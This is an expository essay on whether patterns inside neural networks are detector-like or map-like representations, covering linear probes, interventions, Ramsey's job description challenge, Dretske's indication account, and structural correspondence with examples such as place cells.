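# Detectors, structural representations and the features of neural networks

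## The question, and what can be found inside a network

In the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and, by doing so, helps guide a system's behaviour. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, use the same word for patterns they find inside them. They report that a network represents the sentiment of a review, the squares of a game board or the latitude of a city. Some of these patterns may respond to the presence of something, as a smoke detector does, and others may share the structure of what they represent, as a map does.

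A smoke detector's state correlates with smoke and triggers an alarm, and that is all it does. On a map of a hillside, the distances and angles between the marks match those between the paths, streams and huts, so a walker who has never been there can work out that the eastern path is shorter, or that the bridge comes before the hut. William Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science, argues that only map-like structures function as representations, and he supports the claim with what he calls the job description challenge. Others think that detectors qualify too, or that the contrast does not hold up. The same dispute arises over each pattern that researchers find in a neural network, which may just become active when some condition holds, or may belong to a structure that the network uses in the way the walker uses the map.

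### Vehicle, target, content and consumer

A car's fuel gauge illustrates the vocabulary. A float rides on the petrol in the tank, and its height sets the voltage on a wire. The voltage is the *vehicle*, the physical or computational state that has the job of representing. The petrol in the tank is the *target*, which is what the vehicle has the job of representing. The *content* is how the target has to be for the vehicle to be accurate. The content of one voltage is that the tank is a quarter full, and the content of another is that it is empty. A circuit switches on a warning lamp when the voltage drops below a threshold. That circuit is the *consumer*, the part of the system that takes the vehicle as input and acts on it.

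Content can be inaccurate. If the driver parks on a steep slope, the petrol runs away from the float, the voltage falls and the lamp comes on even though the tank is half full. Correlation alone can't explain why this is an error, because the voltage still tracks the depth of petrol under the float. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace the difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A brain state might occur whenever a person sees a dog, and also when she sees a horse in bad light. The state correlates with dogs, but it correlates even better with "dog, or horse in bad light", and if that is what it represents, it is never wrong. Landau and Keren look to what the system does with the state for help. The warning lamp is there to stop drivers from running out of petrol, and the depth under the float matters only as a guide to how much is left.

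All four terms apply to parts of a system. No one thinks the wire has thoughts about petrol, and the question about neural networks is likewise not whether they have conscious thoughts. For a brain, the question is about patterns of firing and what they do there, whether or not the person or animal is aware of anything.

### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network is a calculation on lists of numbers, carried out by units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to make the outputs more accurate, and nobody decides in advance what any one unit will respond to. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. The activations of one layer, listed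 in order, form an *activation vector*.

Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. In the same way, the activations of a layer of 4,000 units specify a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, where the same geometry applies. This is the layer's *activation space*, and each input corresponds to a point in it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes how language models place "country", "town" and "city" near one another, and "income", "payment" and "costs" in a separate cluster some distance away. A position along a single line through the space could therefore represent something as a gauge does, and the arrangement of many points could represent something as a map does.

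In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the text first breaks into tokens (words or pieces of words) and each token gets a vector. Every layer then computes an update and adds it to that vector. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a rule for it that comes to this:

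hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Aₙ + Mₙ

Here hₙ is the token's vector after layer n. Aₙ is what the layer's attention heads add, drawing on other tokens in the text. Mₙ is the contribution of its multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each token separately. After layer 20, the vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the 20 layers have added. A contribution stays unless a later layer cancels it, so information can remain in the vector long after the last component that uses it.

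A property may correspond to a *direction* rather than a single unit. A direction is a fixed proportion in which to move along several axes at once, such as three steps along the first for every four along the second. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare directions to a set of sliders. For example, training settles on a direction for furriness, and the further along it an input lands, the furrier the thing that the input describes. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts in this way. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which every concept has a direction, from a weak one, on which some do. They list a good deal of support for the weak version and several counterexamples to the strong one.

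A *feature* is a property that a network's activations encode, often as a direction in activation space. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word both for the direction inside the model and for the property of the input, such as positive sentiment, and so confuse the vehicle of a representation with its content. It is clearer to call the property the feature and the direction its vehicle. Barez and colleagues use the word for the structure in activation space, but they also require that its activation predict the concept and be causally relevant to it, a condition missing from many looser uses.

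### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a layer with just two units, in a model that has to continue the sentence "It was 26 degrees in Madrid that July afternoon, so she put on her". Researchers want to know whether the layer encodes the temperature. They run a few thousand sentences of this sort through the model, record the two activations each time, and fit the two weights that best predict the temperature. The result is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier or regression whose training fits it to read a property off a network's activations. Suppose the fit gives

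temperature in tens of degrees = 0.6 × first activation + 0.8 × second activation

and suppose it holds up on sentences that the researchers had kept back. The Madrid sentence produces the activations (3, 1). The probe gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, or 26 degrees. Geometrically, 2.6 is how far the point lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see how the network responds. Here the researchers subtract 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which moves the point back along the same direction to (1.8, −0.6), and let the rest of the model run as usual. The probe now gives 0.6, or 6 degrees.

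What the model writes next depends on how its later layers use the two numbers. Two models, A and B, could have identical activations at this layer but different later layers. In A, the score for "coat" over "T-shirt" is 1.5 minus the quantity that the probe measures. In B, the score is 1 − (0.8 × the first number − 0.6 × the second). Each model writes "coat" if its score is positive.

| | Before, at (3, 1) | After, at (1.8, −0.6) |
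|---|---|---|
| Probe's reading | 26 degrees | 6 degrees |
| Model A's score for "coat" | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| Model B's score for "coat" | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Model A switches from "T-shirt" to "coat". Model B still produces "T-shirt", because the direction it depends on is at right angles to the one along which the researchers moved the point. B's direction may correlate with the month in the sentence, in which case B produces "T-shirt" because July is warm in Madrid. B would then usually be right, but wrong about a freezing July day in Patagonia.

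The probe is equally accurate on both models because their activations are the same, so no better probe could tell them apart. A probe is in effect a consumer that the researchers supply. Its success proves that the temperature can be read from the activations, but not that the model has its own consumer for that information. Here, only the intervention settled whether it does.

### Decodable and used

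Researchers keep their probes simple because a powerful probe could detect things that the network itself does not. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) describes this problem with a phrase from neuroscience, "decoding from the retina". Later processing cannot add information about a scene that was missing from the signal in the eye, so a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's output, although the retina does not recognise objects. This is much less of a concern with a linear probe, because the network's next layer could compute the same weighted sum. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records that some researchers took a linear probe to reveal the features that the model itself uses.

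That last inference fails on model B, and the distinctions in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) explain why. An internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that a later stage could use, and a later stage may actually use it. Successful linear decoding is evidence about the information and its format, and about its usefulness if the researchers chose a property that matters for the task. It doesn't show whether a later stage uses the information, because the probe doesn't measure what happens downstream.

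A probe can recover information that was no help in the task a network was trained on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders, small by present standards, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every main verb in the training sentences was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered the tense of other sentences with up to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and it did no better on encoders trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63%. The probe was itself a small network and may have extracted more than a weighted sum would, but the comparison between the past-tense and mixed-tense encoders still holds.

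In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT, an early transformer language model, uses the properties encoded in its activations. They removed a property from the activations and measured the effect on BERT's word predictions. How well a probe could recover a property did not correlate with how much removing it changed the predictions.

A network can also use information that a probe barely detects. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid and tested it with activation patching, which runs the model on two images, copies the activations at one location from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer changes to match the first. In the middle layers, probes on image patches containing a shape did poorly at recovering the total. Yet when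 the two images had one shape in common, copying the activations at that shape's patch from the run with two shapes into the run with one changed the answer from one to two. In the last layers, probes on such patches scored above 90%, but copying their activations had no effect on the answer.

The same model has a summary slot from which it takes its final answer. Probes recovered the count from this slot by the middle layers, but copying the slot changed the answer only in layers near the end. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that later layers were still adding to the slot, which would have outweighed the earlier change. If they are right, an intervention that has no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer.

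Interpretability papers often use "represents" when they have shown only that a probe works. In machine learning the word can loosely mean any internal encoding of the input, and Landau and Keren don't object to it as engineering language. It misleads when it is used to support a stronger claim. Williams and colleagues give the example of Azaria and Mitchell, who showed in 2023 that a probe could use a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, and titled their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that such probes generalised badly, and that a state qualifies as a belief only if it drives behaviour appropriate to its content. Marks and Tegmark then built better datasets and intervened on the activations to test whether they drive the model's behaviour.

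The weights of a truth probe can be a poor guide to what a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines one such probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. The directions closest to the probe's overlapped by only about 12% with those the model relied on. Removing directions that the probe and the model shared flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for directions that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. These results cover one probe on one model, and even the most effective removal left most outputs unchanged.

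When intervening on a vehicle does change the output, this shows that the system uses the vehicle, but not what its content is or how the system uses it. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog. Biologists have known for decades that a region of its brain responds to small dark moving spots and makes it snap at prey, but they still disagree about what the activity there represents and in what format. The test also doesn't distinguish detectors from maps. Cutting the wire from a smoke detector's sensor keeps the alarm silent, so the sensor's state passes the test as easily as the walker's map would.

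## The job description challenge and why detectors are said to fail it

Cutting the wire leaves open whether a smoke detector's sensor represents smoke or merely sets off the alarm. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, complained that cognitive scientists had largely stopped asking this kind of question and applied the word "representation" to almost any internal state that helps to cause behaviour. He compares them with sixteenth-century astronomers. Ptolemy had put the stars on a solid sphere that turned around the earth each day, which explained why they kept their positions relative to one another. Copernicus had the earth turn instead, so the stars no longer needed anything to hold them in place, but he kept the spheres. Ramsey thinks something similar happened to representations. They helped to explain behaviour in older theories, on which the mind manipulates symbols much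 as a conventional computer program does. Researchers then carried them over into theories about neurons and networks, where he thinks most of them have no explanatory role.

### Content and function

A representation must have content and also function as a representation in the system that contains it. Ramsey's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, explains the difference with a compass. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, and this dependence gives the needle its content. But someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing what a compass is for. The compass functions as a representation because people look at the needle to find out which way is north.

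Philosophers have written a great deal about where content comes from, but Ramsey thinks they have neglected how representations function. His *job description challenge* is the demand that anyone who posits an internal representation explain how it functions as one. He imagines a scientist who announces that some structure in the body is a pump. When a colleague asks how it pumps, she replies that it only absorbs a certain chemical. She may be right about what the structure does, but that makes it a sponge rather than a pump. Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, added that some theories which look like rivals may answer different questions, one about content and the other about function, so a full account could use both.

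Unlike the compass, an internal state has no person to read it. If a theory puts an intelligent reader inside the head to interpret the state, it assumes the abilities it was supposed to explain. If it replaces the reader with ordinary causes and effects, it may lose whatever made the state a representation. Ramsey wants a description that mentions only ordinary causes and effects and still makes clear why "representation" is the right word.

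Ramsey suspects that every short definition of representation will have counterexamples, because "representation", like "game", is a word for a loose family of things with no single feature in common. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1980 that a thing X designates a thing Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey objects that, by this definition, a cold beer designates the food he has already eaten, because his digestion takes the beer as input and what it does next depends on that food.

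To apply the job description challenge, a theorist works out exactly what a state does in its system and then asks whether this resembles what maps, models and other uncontroversial representations do. Facchin describes both possible outcomes in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*. A pattern of neural activity is a representation if it works the way a model does, because models are representations, but not if it works the way a battery does. One could still say that the battery's charge represents how long the process can keep running, but this would add nothing, and it might lead a researcher to investigate how the battery encodes content when the useful question is how it stores energy.

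Ramsey expects the states a theory calls representations to resemble ordinary representations, although physicists don't expect "work" in their sense to resemble ordinary work. To explain why, he imagines a theorist who claims to have a representational theory of disease but uses "representations" to mean viruses and bacteria. The theory would explain illness, but no representation would play any part in the explanation. People who call a state a representation also draw conclusions from it, for example that the state can be false and that a false one may explain a mistake. They aren't entitled to these conclusions if the state only shares a name with ordinary representations.

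Ramsey admits that the comparison ends in a judgement call. Two people can agree on every detail of a mechanism and still disagree about whether it is enough like a map.

### Indication, and the job of indicating

A *detector* is a state that reliably occurs with some condition and triggers an effect. Ramsey prefers the word "receptor", but a summary of his fourth chapter, *The receptor notion and its problems*, notes that neuroscientists often call such states detectors. They may say that a single neuron represents whatever makes it fire the most. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known defence of the idea in books published in 1981 and 1988. Facchin reconstructs Dretske's account as having two parts, *indication* and the function of indicating.

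A smoke alarm in a flat where the bathroom opens onto the hall can illustrate both. Suppose that over 1,000 evenings the sensor behaves like this:

| | Evenings | Sensor trips | Sensor stays quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Steam from the shower, no smoke | 100 | 12 | 88 |
| Neither | 880 | 0 | 880 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |

Under Dretske's early definition, a state V indicates a condition T only if T is certain given V, or P(T|V) = 1. There is no smoke on 12 of the 30 evenings when the sensor trips, so P(smoke|trip) is 18/30 and the sensor doesn't indicate smoke. It does indicate "smoke or steam", because one or the other is always present when it trips. This brings back Fodor's problem of the dog and the horse in bad light.

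His later definition requires only that V raise the probability of T, so that P(T|V) > P(T). T must be one of the conditions that together make up the certain one, which here is smoke or steam. Smoke occurs on 20 evenings in 1,000, a probability of 0.02, and a trip raises that to 0.6, so the trip indicates smoke. It also raises the probability of steam from 0.1 to 12/30, or 0.4, so it indicates steam too.

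The function of indicating removes the ambiguity. A state has the function of indicating T if some process recruited it into the system *because* it indicates T. The manufacturer put the sensor in the alarm because its trips indicate smoke, not because they indicate steam. The content of a trip is therefore smoke, and the 12 trips caused by steam are errors. The requirement also excludes things that indicate without having that function. Sea level indicates the moon's position, but nobody thinks it represents the moon, and Facchin points out that it cannot misrepresent the moon.

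Recruitment doesn't require a designer. In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Ganson gives Dretske's example of a predator that eats insects and has some bad experiences with wasps. The wasps' colouring produces a signal in its eyes, and an unpleasant meal is more likely when that signal occurs. Because of this, learning connects the signal to avoidance, and the signal acquires the function of indicating unpleasant meals. Natural selection can do the same over generations. Facchin reports that philosophers typically accept learning, selection and deliberate design as ways of recruiting a state.

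### Thermostats and firing pins

Facchin illustrates the case against detectors with devices that meet Dretske's conditions. In a thermostat, a strip of two metals that expand at different rates bends as the temperature changes, and switches the furnace on or off. In a gun, the firing pin strikes the cartridge when someone pulls the trigger. Put as a series of steps, the argument goes like this:

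1. If Dretske is right, any state represents a condition if some process recruited it because it indicates that condition.
2. The bend in the strip indicates the temperature, and the contact of the firing pin indicates that someone has pulled the trigger. Designers included both parts for this reason.
3. Neither part is a representation. Each is only a causal relay, which passes an effect from one part of the device to the next.
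4. So recruitment for indicating is not enough to make a state a representation.
5. Detectors in brains and neural networks have no further role that would make them representations. They are relays too.

The firing pin literally meets Dretske's conditions, though the second step may seem doubtful because a gun doesn't need to find anything out. The probability that someone has pulled the trigger is low at most times and very high when the pin is touching the cartridge. Guns have firing pins because this connection lets the shooter control when the gun goes off. One could reply that the pin's job is to strike the cartridge, not to indicate anything. The thermostat is a better example, and Dretske himself used it to explain recruitment.

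*Representation Re-construed* credits Ramsey with two more examples against the view that indication is enough for representation. On that view, smoke would represent fire, and rusting iron would represent water and oxygen. Dretske can exclude both, because nobody recruited the smoke of a forest fire or the rust on an old gate for what it indicates. Refuting his full account requires cases like the strip.

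The third step depends on the comparison with ordinary representations. An engineer can explain completely how the gun fires by saying that the finger moves the trigger, the trigger releases the pin, and the pin sets off the charge. Adding that the pin represents the trigger doesn't improve the explanation. But it is hard to explain why a walker with a map chose a path without mentioning what the map shows.

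Some critics accept all of the argument except the last step, which is a claim about what scientists mean. *Representation Re-construed* agrees that it would be absurd to count the firing pin, but doubts that cognitive scientists' notion of representation is as thin as Ramsey claims. A commenter under the blog post *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* suggested nearly the opposite, that neuroscientists' own notion is roughly one of indication. If the commenter is right, Ramsey has described their practice fairly and the question is whether they should change it.

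### Three costs of calling relays representations

A defender of detectors could simply accept that the strip and the pin are representations. Facchin lists three costs of doing so.

The first is that representations would be everywhere, a result that he and Ramsey call *panrepresentationalism*. This is a problem only for content that a state has independently of anyone's interpretation, so it doesn't arise when two people at a table agree that a mug stands for Napoleon. If every part that reliably responds to some condition represents it, the claim that the mind uses representations is no longer interesting. *Demands on a representational theory* gives the example of a purely mechanical explanation of some mental ability. Such an explanation would almost certainly mention internal states that respond to particular inputs, so it would count as representational. Ramsey thinks that evidence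 should be able to decide whether the mind uses representations, and under this notion of representation it never could.

If a representation must have a function in Dretske's sense, representations are not everywhere, because stones and puddles have no such function. They would still be very common in neural networks, where a great many units respond as they do because responding to something was useful during training. If that is enough to make a unit a representation, a researcher who reports that a unit represents some property has said little more than that the unit responds to the property and that this is useful to the network.

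The second problem is that the notion would apply to thermostats and guns, so it would not pick out anything distinctively psychological. Facchin concedes that "distinctively psychological" is hard to define exactly. This problem matters to those who hope to use representation to distinguish minds from other mechanisms, but much less to an engineer who wants to know how a language model works.

The third, and most serious, is that the label would explain nothing. In a review of Ramsey's book, Sprevak reports Ramsey's view that one could redescribe most of the states that cognitive scientists call representations as relays or dispositions, and that their research could go on in much the same way. The example of the coat and the T-shirt shows how this might apply to a neural network. Model A writes "T-shirt" because 1.5 minus 2.6 is negative. This arithmetic fully accounts for the output and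 involves neither degrees nor weather. If the activation represents 26 degrees, that fact should explain something that the arithmetic leaves out.

### Hidden units in early neural networks

Ramsey's doubts began with the *connectionist* models that researchers were developing in San Diego when he was a graduate student there in the mid-1980s. These were small neural networks that learned tasks such as classifying sonar signals or pronouncing written English, and they had *hidden units* between their input and output. Researchers often said that a hidden unit represented whatever feature of the input activated it most, and that a whole layer represented the input patterns that best correlated with its activity. When Ramsey asked how the hidden units functioned as representations, the usual reply was a shrug and "what else could they be doing?"

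Ramsey answered that hidden units could be relays. A hidden unit responds to certain inputs and influences the units after it, and he argued that in these cases the explanation would lose nothing if it left out content. He published a version of the argument in 1997. The philosopher of science William Bechtel objected that, if it worked, it would also count against representations in a much wider range of theories. Ramsey accepted this as a finding about those theories and wrote the book.

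He wrote that most of the theories he criticised might still prove workable as models of the mind once their authors stopped describing relays as representations. If one of them proved correct, the brain would perform the task in question without representations. Psychologists would then have moved closer to behaviourism than they realised, since behaviourists such as Clark Hull had also proposed internal states that mediate between a stimulus and a response.

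Ramsey judged the explanations people had given of these networks, and he didn't claim that no network could contain a representation. For each theory, he asked whether its states function as representations given the mechanisms the theory describes. The answer may change when a researcher learns more about what a network does with its hidden units, because the researcher then has a different mechanism to describe.

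### Defenders of detectors

Ganson calls those who share Ramsey's view *chauvinists* and their opponents *liberals*. The third step of the argument assumes that a state which is only a link in a causal chain can't also be a representation, and liberals reject that assumption. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga goes further than most liberals and argues that many detectors are full representations, not just borderline ones. He relies on three things that people generally expect of a representation: its content helps to explain behaviour, attributing content to it usefully guides research, and it can be false.

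His main example is a cricket that bats hunt at night. The cricket has 60 to 70 auditory receptors in each ear, and about a quarter of them respond best to high frequencies, including the ultrasound that bats emit. These receptors excite a neuron called AN2, and when AN2 fires, the cricket steers away. AN2 is simple in one respect, since its firing is both necessary and sufficient for the escape.

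Artiga uses Dretske's distinction between two kinds of cause to explain what content could add. When a cricket steers away from a bat, the *triggering cause* is the bat, whose call makes the cricket's AN2 neuron fire. A *structuring cause* explains why AN2's firing leads to steering away rather than singing. In the cricket's ancestors, AN2 tended to fire when bats were present, and the crickets that fled survived more often. So the fact that AN2 indicates bats explains why the cricket has the chain from ear to wing that makes it turn.

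Dretske would not have accepted this, because he thought that indication explains behaviour only if the individual learned the response. Natural selection may explain why most crickets flee from bats, but he denied that it explains why a particular cricket does, any more than Clyde's preference for redheads explains why his girlfriend Doris has red hair. Artiga replies that most philosophers now reject this view of what selection can explain. But the strip in a thermostat has a structuring cause too, namely that the designer knew what its bending indicates. A chauvinist can say that a structuring cause explains how a relay came to be there but doesn't show that the relay is now anything more than a relay.

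Ganson's paper is largely a reply to another of Dretske's arguments. Some frogs are so poisonous that no predator survives to learn from a mistake, so the avoidance of bright colours has to evolve by natural selection. Suppose 90 of every 100 bright frogs in a valley are poisonous, and predators avoid all 100. Harmless mimics then spread until all the bright frogs are mimics. The predators' visual signal no longer indicates poison, but they still avoid every bright frog. Dretske concluded that the indication had no effect on the behaviour. Learned avoidance, by contrast, would usually fade once it stopped being useful.

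Ganson agrees about what the predators do, but asks why avoiding bright frogs succeeds. Avoidance was the right response 90 times out of 100 before the mimics arrived, and is never the right response afterwards. The causal chain from the eye to the muscles stays the same, so it can't explain the difference. The information that the signal carries does change.

This is a good answer to the charge that content explains nothing. It also applies to the network example, because the arithmetic explains why Model A writes "T-shirt" but not why "T-shirt" is usually a sensible thing to write. However, the thermostat also seems to pass Ganson's test. If it hangs in a patch of sunlight, the strip will bend and switch off the furnace exactly as before, while the rest of the house gets cold. The thermostat fails because the strip no longer carries information about the temperature of the house. Ganson's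 argument is about the senses of living things, but nothing in it obviously depends on their being alive. A liberal might be content to call the strip a very simple representation. Ramsey's argument starts by treating that conclusion as absurd, but since he relies on a judgement of resemblance, he has no further argument to force the liberal to agree.

The possibility of error gives the defenders only limited help. Ramsey insists that a state which could never misrepresent would not be a representation, and Dretske's notion of function was meant to allow for mistakes. The smoke alarm in the table makes 12 mistakes, but no manufacturer settles what the cricket's AN2 is for. If its function is to indicate bats, a loudspeaker playing ultrasound causes an error, but not if its function is to indicate ultrasound. Artiga sets aside the choice between "bat", "predator" and "deadly flying mammal"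 because each would explain the escape equally well. "Ultrasound" is harder to set aside, because it is the only one of these contents on which the loudspeaker causes no error. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning also fails to explain how misrepresentation is possible. Even a solution to this problem wouldn't distinguish the cricket from the devices, since a thermostat in the sun misrepresents the house's temperature in much the same sense.

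Many chauvinists therefore require instead that a representation be able to function independently of any particular stimulus. A walker can plan a route from a map at home, but a smoke alarm's sensor does nothing until something sets it off. Ward (2026) counts a state that directs behaviour as a representation only if it is not tied to particular behaviours. Ganson thinks it is a mistake to require independence from the stimulus, because biologists routinely explain reflexes by the information that the senses carry, and he sees no reason why they should stop.

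## What makes an internal structure work like a map

Anyone who claims that a brain or a neural network contains something like the walker's map has to say which things would match and how the system would have to use the match.

### Relations that match

A *structural correspondence* is a mapping from vehicles to things in the world under which relations among the vehicles match relations among the things. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, takes a formal version of this from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Call the vehicles v₁, v₂ and so on. V is a relation that can hold between two vehicles, and H is a relation that can hold between two things in the world. V corresponds to H if there is a function f that assigns one of the things to each vehicle, leaves none of the things out, and satisfies

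V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

for every pair of vehicles. The double arrow means that the left side is true exactly when the right side is. On a map with a scale of 1 cm to 1 km, the vehicles might be dots and f might take each dot to a village. If V is "less than 5 cm apart" and H is "less than 5 km apart", the formula holds for every pair of dots on an accurate map. Two vehicles may share a target, as when two neurons both stand for the same corner of a room.

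Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie gave a looser definition in 2004, which Facchin sets out in three clauses. First, at least some features of the vehicle map one-to-one onto features of the target. Second, at least some relations among those features map one-to-one onto relations among the features of the target. Third, whenever two features of the vehicle stand in one of these relations, the matching features of the target stand in the matching relation. O'Brien and Opie call this *second-order resemblance*. Green ink has a first-order resemblance to a green forest because they share a property. The colours on a weather map resemble temperatures only at second order, because red ink is no warmer than blue ink but the colours run from blue to red as the temperatures run from cold to hot. Similarly, a brain could have a second-order resemblance to a hillside even if nothing in the brain is steep.

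### Why correspondence is cheap

Four coins can be paired with four towns in 24 ways. Given any of these pairings and any relation between the towns, we can define a matching relation between the coins. For example, if the relation is "has a larger population than", one coin "outranks" another when its town has the larger population. The coins then correspond structurally to the towns. The definition allows this because it counts any set of ordered pairs as a relation. Four coins have 16 ordered pairs, including each coin paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations among them. With enough coins, the same method works for any set of things and any relation between them.

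Shea's illustration is the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London. Under some mapping, they correspond to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India, yet the British still went to great trouble to survey the country. The survey gave them a map on which distances on paper, which a reader can easily see, corresponded to distances on the ground, which mattered to the colonial government.

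Allowing only natural relations, such as distance or loudness, might exclude "outranks", but Shea thinks this would be too strict if it applied to both the vehicles and the world, and would need a justification anyway. It would also let in correspondences that the system doesn't use. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Shea notes that eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes. Facchin discusses a version of the example in which the pitch of the calls falls in the same order. Pitch and height are both natural relations, and they match. But a vervet that hears the eagle call just responds to it, without comparing it with the other calls, and learns nothing about height from them.

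### Exploitation

Shea's solution is to restrict the relations by looking at the system that contains the vehicles. A correspondence between V and H is *exploitable* if it meets two requirements:

1. Processing in the system is systematically sensitive to V.
2. H, and the things it relates, matter to the system's task.

The correspondence is *exploited* if it also helps explain why the system succeeds at the task. "Systematically" means V has the same kind of effect whichever vehicles it relates. If V comes in degrees, the effect should vary with the degree.

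Shea illustrates the first requirement with the colour of neurons. Suppose neurons in a rat's brain that respond to nearby places happened to be similar in shade. A scientist with a microscope could use the shades to work out which places were close together, but the rat couldn't, because processing in its brain isn't sensitive to the colour of its cell bodies. The scientist would be supplying the consumer, as researchers do when they train a probe.

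A neuron's position may be irrelevant to what it does, even where the layout of neurons looks like a map. In the primary visual cortex, where the brain begins to process signals from the eyes, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. Artiga describes one explanation, that this layout saves energy. Cells that respond to neighbouring parts of the scene tend to need strong connections, and short connections use less energy than long ones. If this is the only reason for the layout, moving the cells while keeping their connections the same would not affect how well the animal sees. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether later processing is sensitive to where the cells are.

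A correspondence can also be obvious and useful to the system but still unexploited in Shea's sense. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance that varies systematically with the direction of the food, so similar dances indicate similar directions. But a bee that watches a dance doesn't compare it with any other dance before flying off. It chooses a direction using only what that one dance indicates.

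### Place cells in the rat

The standard example of a correspondence that an animal exploits comes from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons there, now called *place cells*, fire mainly when a rat is in a particular area. One cell might fire in the top right corner of a box, and another halfway down the left side.

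A single place cell can serve as a detector. If the rat learns that pressing a lever in the top right corner produces food, it needs only a link from the corner to the cell and another from the cell to the action. What matters for a map is *co-activation*, the tendency of place cells for nearby locations to activate each other. The physical layout of place cells doesn't form a map, as that of cells in the visual cortex seems to. Artiga reports that two neighbouring place cells are hardly more likely to stand for nearby places than any other two.

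Place cells also fire when the rat is not in the places they stand for. While it rests or sleeps, they fire in sequences that correspond to routes. Shortly before it sets off, the cells that will fire along its path sometimes fire in the same order, which researchers call *preplay*. To complete the example, Shea and Artiga both suppose that the rat chooses the shortest route by choosing the shortest sequence. If the sequence for the left passage to the food involves eight cells and the one for the right passage involves five, the rat goes right. This works only because cells that activate each other stand for places that are close together. If the cells for opposite corners of the box activated each other, a short sequence could correspond to a long walk.

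The recordings show that preplay happens, and the evidence suggests that rats use it for planning. The idea that they do this by comparing the lengths of sequences is a simplification, and Shea thinks the search probably runs through many routes at once. If something like this is right, the correspondence meets both of his requirements, because processing is sensitive to co-activation and the distance between places matters to an animal trying to reach food.

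The second requirement also helps settle what co-activation represents. Even if nearby parts of the box were also similar in brightness, and co-activation matched that similarity better than it matched distance, Shea would still say that co-activation represents distance. This is because distance directly explains how the rat finds the food, whereas brightness could explain it only by correlating with distance.

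It also follows that a place cell could have content without ever having responded to a place. Shea imagines adding a cell that is linked to some of the others but never triggered by the rat's location. Its links would determine which place it stands for, just as the position of an unlabelled dot on a map determines which spot the dot marks. A smoke alarm's sensor has content only because of what sets it off, so it could not get content this way.

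### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Paweł Gładziejewski, a philosopher of cognitive science, has proposed conditions that are meant to answer Ramsey's job description challenge. Facchin considers them the most demanding account of structural representation available. A vehicle V functions as a structural representation of a target T in a system if:

1. V and T are structurally similar.
2. The system exploits this similarity to guide its actions towards T.
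3. V can be decoupled from T.
4. The system can detect errors in V.

The argument for these four features is the kind of comparison that Ramsey's challenge invites. They are the features that let a map do its job, so a part of a system that has all four works as a map does and is therefore a representation.

The similarity in the first condition is O'Brien and Opie's second-order resemblance. An old objection to explaining representation by resemblance is that a hill resembles its map as much as the map resembles the hill, and the map resembles itself perfectly. The condition about action deals with this objection because a walker uses the map to get around the hill, not the reverse.

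Decoupling can be weak or strong. V is *weakly* decoupled if no causal chain runs from T to both V and V's consumer. For example, a walker's paper map is weakly decoupled from the hill she is on, because the hill affects her but not what is printed on the map. V is *strongly* decoupled if the system has no causal contact with T, as when she uses a map to plan a trip to a city she has never seen. This is a clear example of *off-line use*, in which a system uses a vehicle without current causal contact with the target.

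*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) explains why this matters by comparing two people who cross the same city. One has made the journey many times and simply responds to what she sees, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other is new to the city and follows a satellite navigation system, so what he does depends on what happens inside the device, including its stored map, as well as on the streets. Detectors guide behaviour the way the church guides the first traveller.

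They also describe a system with no senses, whose internal states change in step with its surroundings because it simulates them. Nothing outside causes these states to change, though an observer might take them for detectors because they correlate with outside events. The system copes with its surroundings only because its internal process unfolds as the external one does.

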